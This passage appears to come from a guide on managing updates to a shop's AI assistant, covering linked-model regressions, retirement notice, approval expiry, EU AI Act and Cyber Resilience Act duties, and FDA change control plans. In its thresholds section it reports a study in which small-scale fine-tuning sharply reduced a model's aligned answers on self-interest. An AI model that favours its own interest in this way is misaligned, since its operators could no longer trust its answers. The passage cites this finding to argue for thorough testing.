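In a hypothetical example from CERRE, one hospital AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

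The shop's two models are linked in a similar way, because the open-weight model passes on questions it finds too hard. Suppose its replacement is more confident and passes on fewer:

| Questions | Share | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, always handled by the open-weight model | 70% | 95% | 96% |
| Harder, moved from the hosted model to the open-weight one | 20% | 95% | 70% |
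| Hardest, always handled by the hosted model | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 93.5% | 89.2% |

The new model would score better on a test of routine questions, and the hosted model hasn't changed. The shop would see the loss only by running the regression set through the complete assistant. An easier warning sign to check is the share of questions that reach the hosted model, which here falls from 30% to 10%.

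### Models that nobody can restore

Once a provider retires a hosted model, the shop can't go back to it, so the notice period limits how long the shop can wait. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and a full reassessment takes one person three weeks. If the first replacement fails and the shop has to assess a second, the two assessments take six weeks, leaving about two and a half of the 60 days' notice. The shop should start soon after the announcement or keep a second, already assessed model ready. The assistant shouldn't depend on a preview model that may be retired with two weeks' notice, because that is too short for even one full reassessment.

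### An expiry date

Some changes will get past every check, so approval should expire. Suppose one such change happens every five years and does $50 of harm a day, and a full reassessment has a 90% chance of finding it. The cost model for check intervals then gives a best interval of about two years. Expiry after one year would cost about 28% more, which may be worth paying because those inputs are guesses. A full reassessment done for any other reason resets the expiry date.

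An expiry date needs a consequence, or people will ignore it. For example, the assistant could lose access to the refund tool until someone renews the approval.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, education and credit assessment. The shop's assistant probably isn't one, but it could become one if the shop used it to decide which customers may buy on credit.

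A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment to show that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if only the current user will continue to run the system. A change is substantial if it wasn't foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

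The Act's explanatory text (European Commission, *Recital 128*) gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A routine vLLM patch probably wouldn't count as one, since the EU product guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A new base model is a less clear case. CERRE considers a vendor that replaces the model inside a hiring system and concludes that the answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update.

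For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 also exempts changes that the provider specified in advance. Providers of other systems can benefit from planning too, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that they foresaw in the original assessment.

The law is less clear about small changes that add up. Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, covered "a modification or a series of modifications", while the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* refers to "a change". A company that made ten small updates could argue that none was substantial. A regulator could reply that the original assessment is the reference point, so the tenth update is substantial if it takes the system outside what that assessment covered.

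Providers must also monitor their systems after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, this includes interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which would cover the hospital example. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets these dates:

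- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices

Systems already on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to put off useful updates. The amendment also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If the shop's assistant were high-risk, the shop could use such an agreement to ask the hosted model's provider for notice of changes, but it would have no such right against the maintainers of vLLM.

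### Modifying a general-purpose model

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as large language models. A company that modifies one may become its provider in law, with duties such as documenting the model and respecting copyright. The European Commission (2025) suggests treating the company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

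For models of the same size, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the shop's open-weight model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of customer conversations would use about 1/500,000 of that.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act considers a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that reaches it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

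### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The Act's other product requirements take effect in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

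Organizations that support open-source projects must also report to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). A shop that only uses LiteLLM isn't its manufacturer, so this duty would fall on LiteLLM's developer. The shop still has to decide what to retest when it hears of an attack.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the planned modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI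 for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

The final guidance dates from August 2025. International regulators have since finalized principles for similar plans elsewhere, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Devices that use generative AI may need different rules, and on 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor such devices.

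A plan approved in advance doesn't solve the problem of interactions. In CERRE's hospital example, the update to the risk estimates was part of such a plan.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

Fixed thresholds are predictable, and a team in a hurry can't easily argue its way around them. That matters under the AI Act because most providers of the high-risk uses it lists assess their own systems, so the company that decides whether a change is substantial also pays for the new assessment. Companies also have few official standards to guide their judgement. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

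But a computation threshold can miss large changes in a model's behavior. Kaplan's fine-tuning on 6,000 medical answers cut one model's share of aligned answers on self-interest by up to 43 points, while using far less than the Commission's threshold of a third of the original computation. This isn't an error in the rule, which decides who has a provider's legal duties, but the threshold would be a poor guide to how much testing a modified model needs.

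A person can also weigh context missing from a number, such as whether the loss of accuracy affects information about opening hours or refunds. CERRE suggests supporting general criteria with numerical thresholds where feasible and lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, but it expects case-by-case judgement to remain necessary. The Commission also expects to need such judgement alongside its own guidelines, which aren't legally binding.

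Change plans combine the two approaches, because people use their judgement in advance to set limits that later apply automatically. This works only if the plan is narrow. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define their original assessment, and a plan that allowed "any newer model from the same developer" would exempt almost everything. A better plan for the shop would allow vLLM patches without a full reassessment if no category falls more than 2 points below March and 765 privacy prompts produce no leak. With independent prompts, that result would rule out a leak rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence:

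$$1-0.05^{1/765}\approx 0.0039$$

The triggers in the table of responses should set the minimum testing for the shop. Any engineer who is worried about a change can order more. Ordering less should require written reasons and the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for getting the update out on time.
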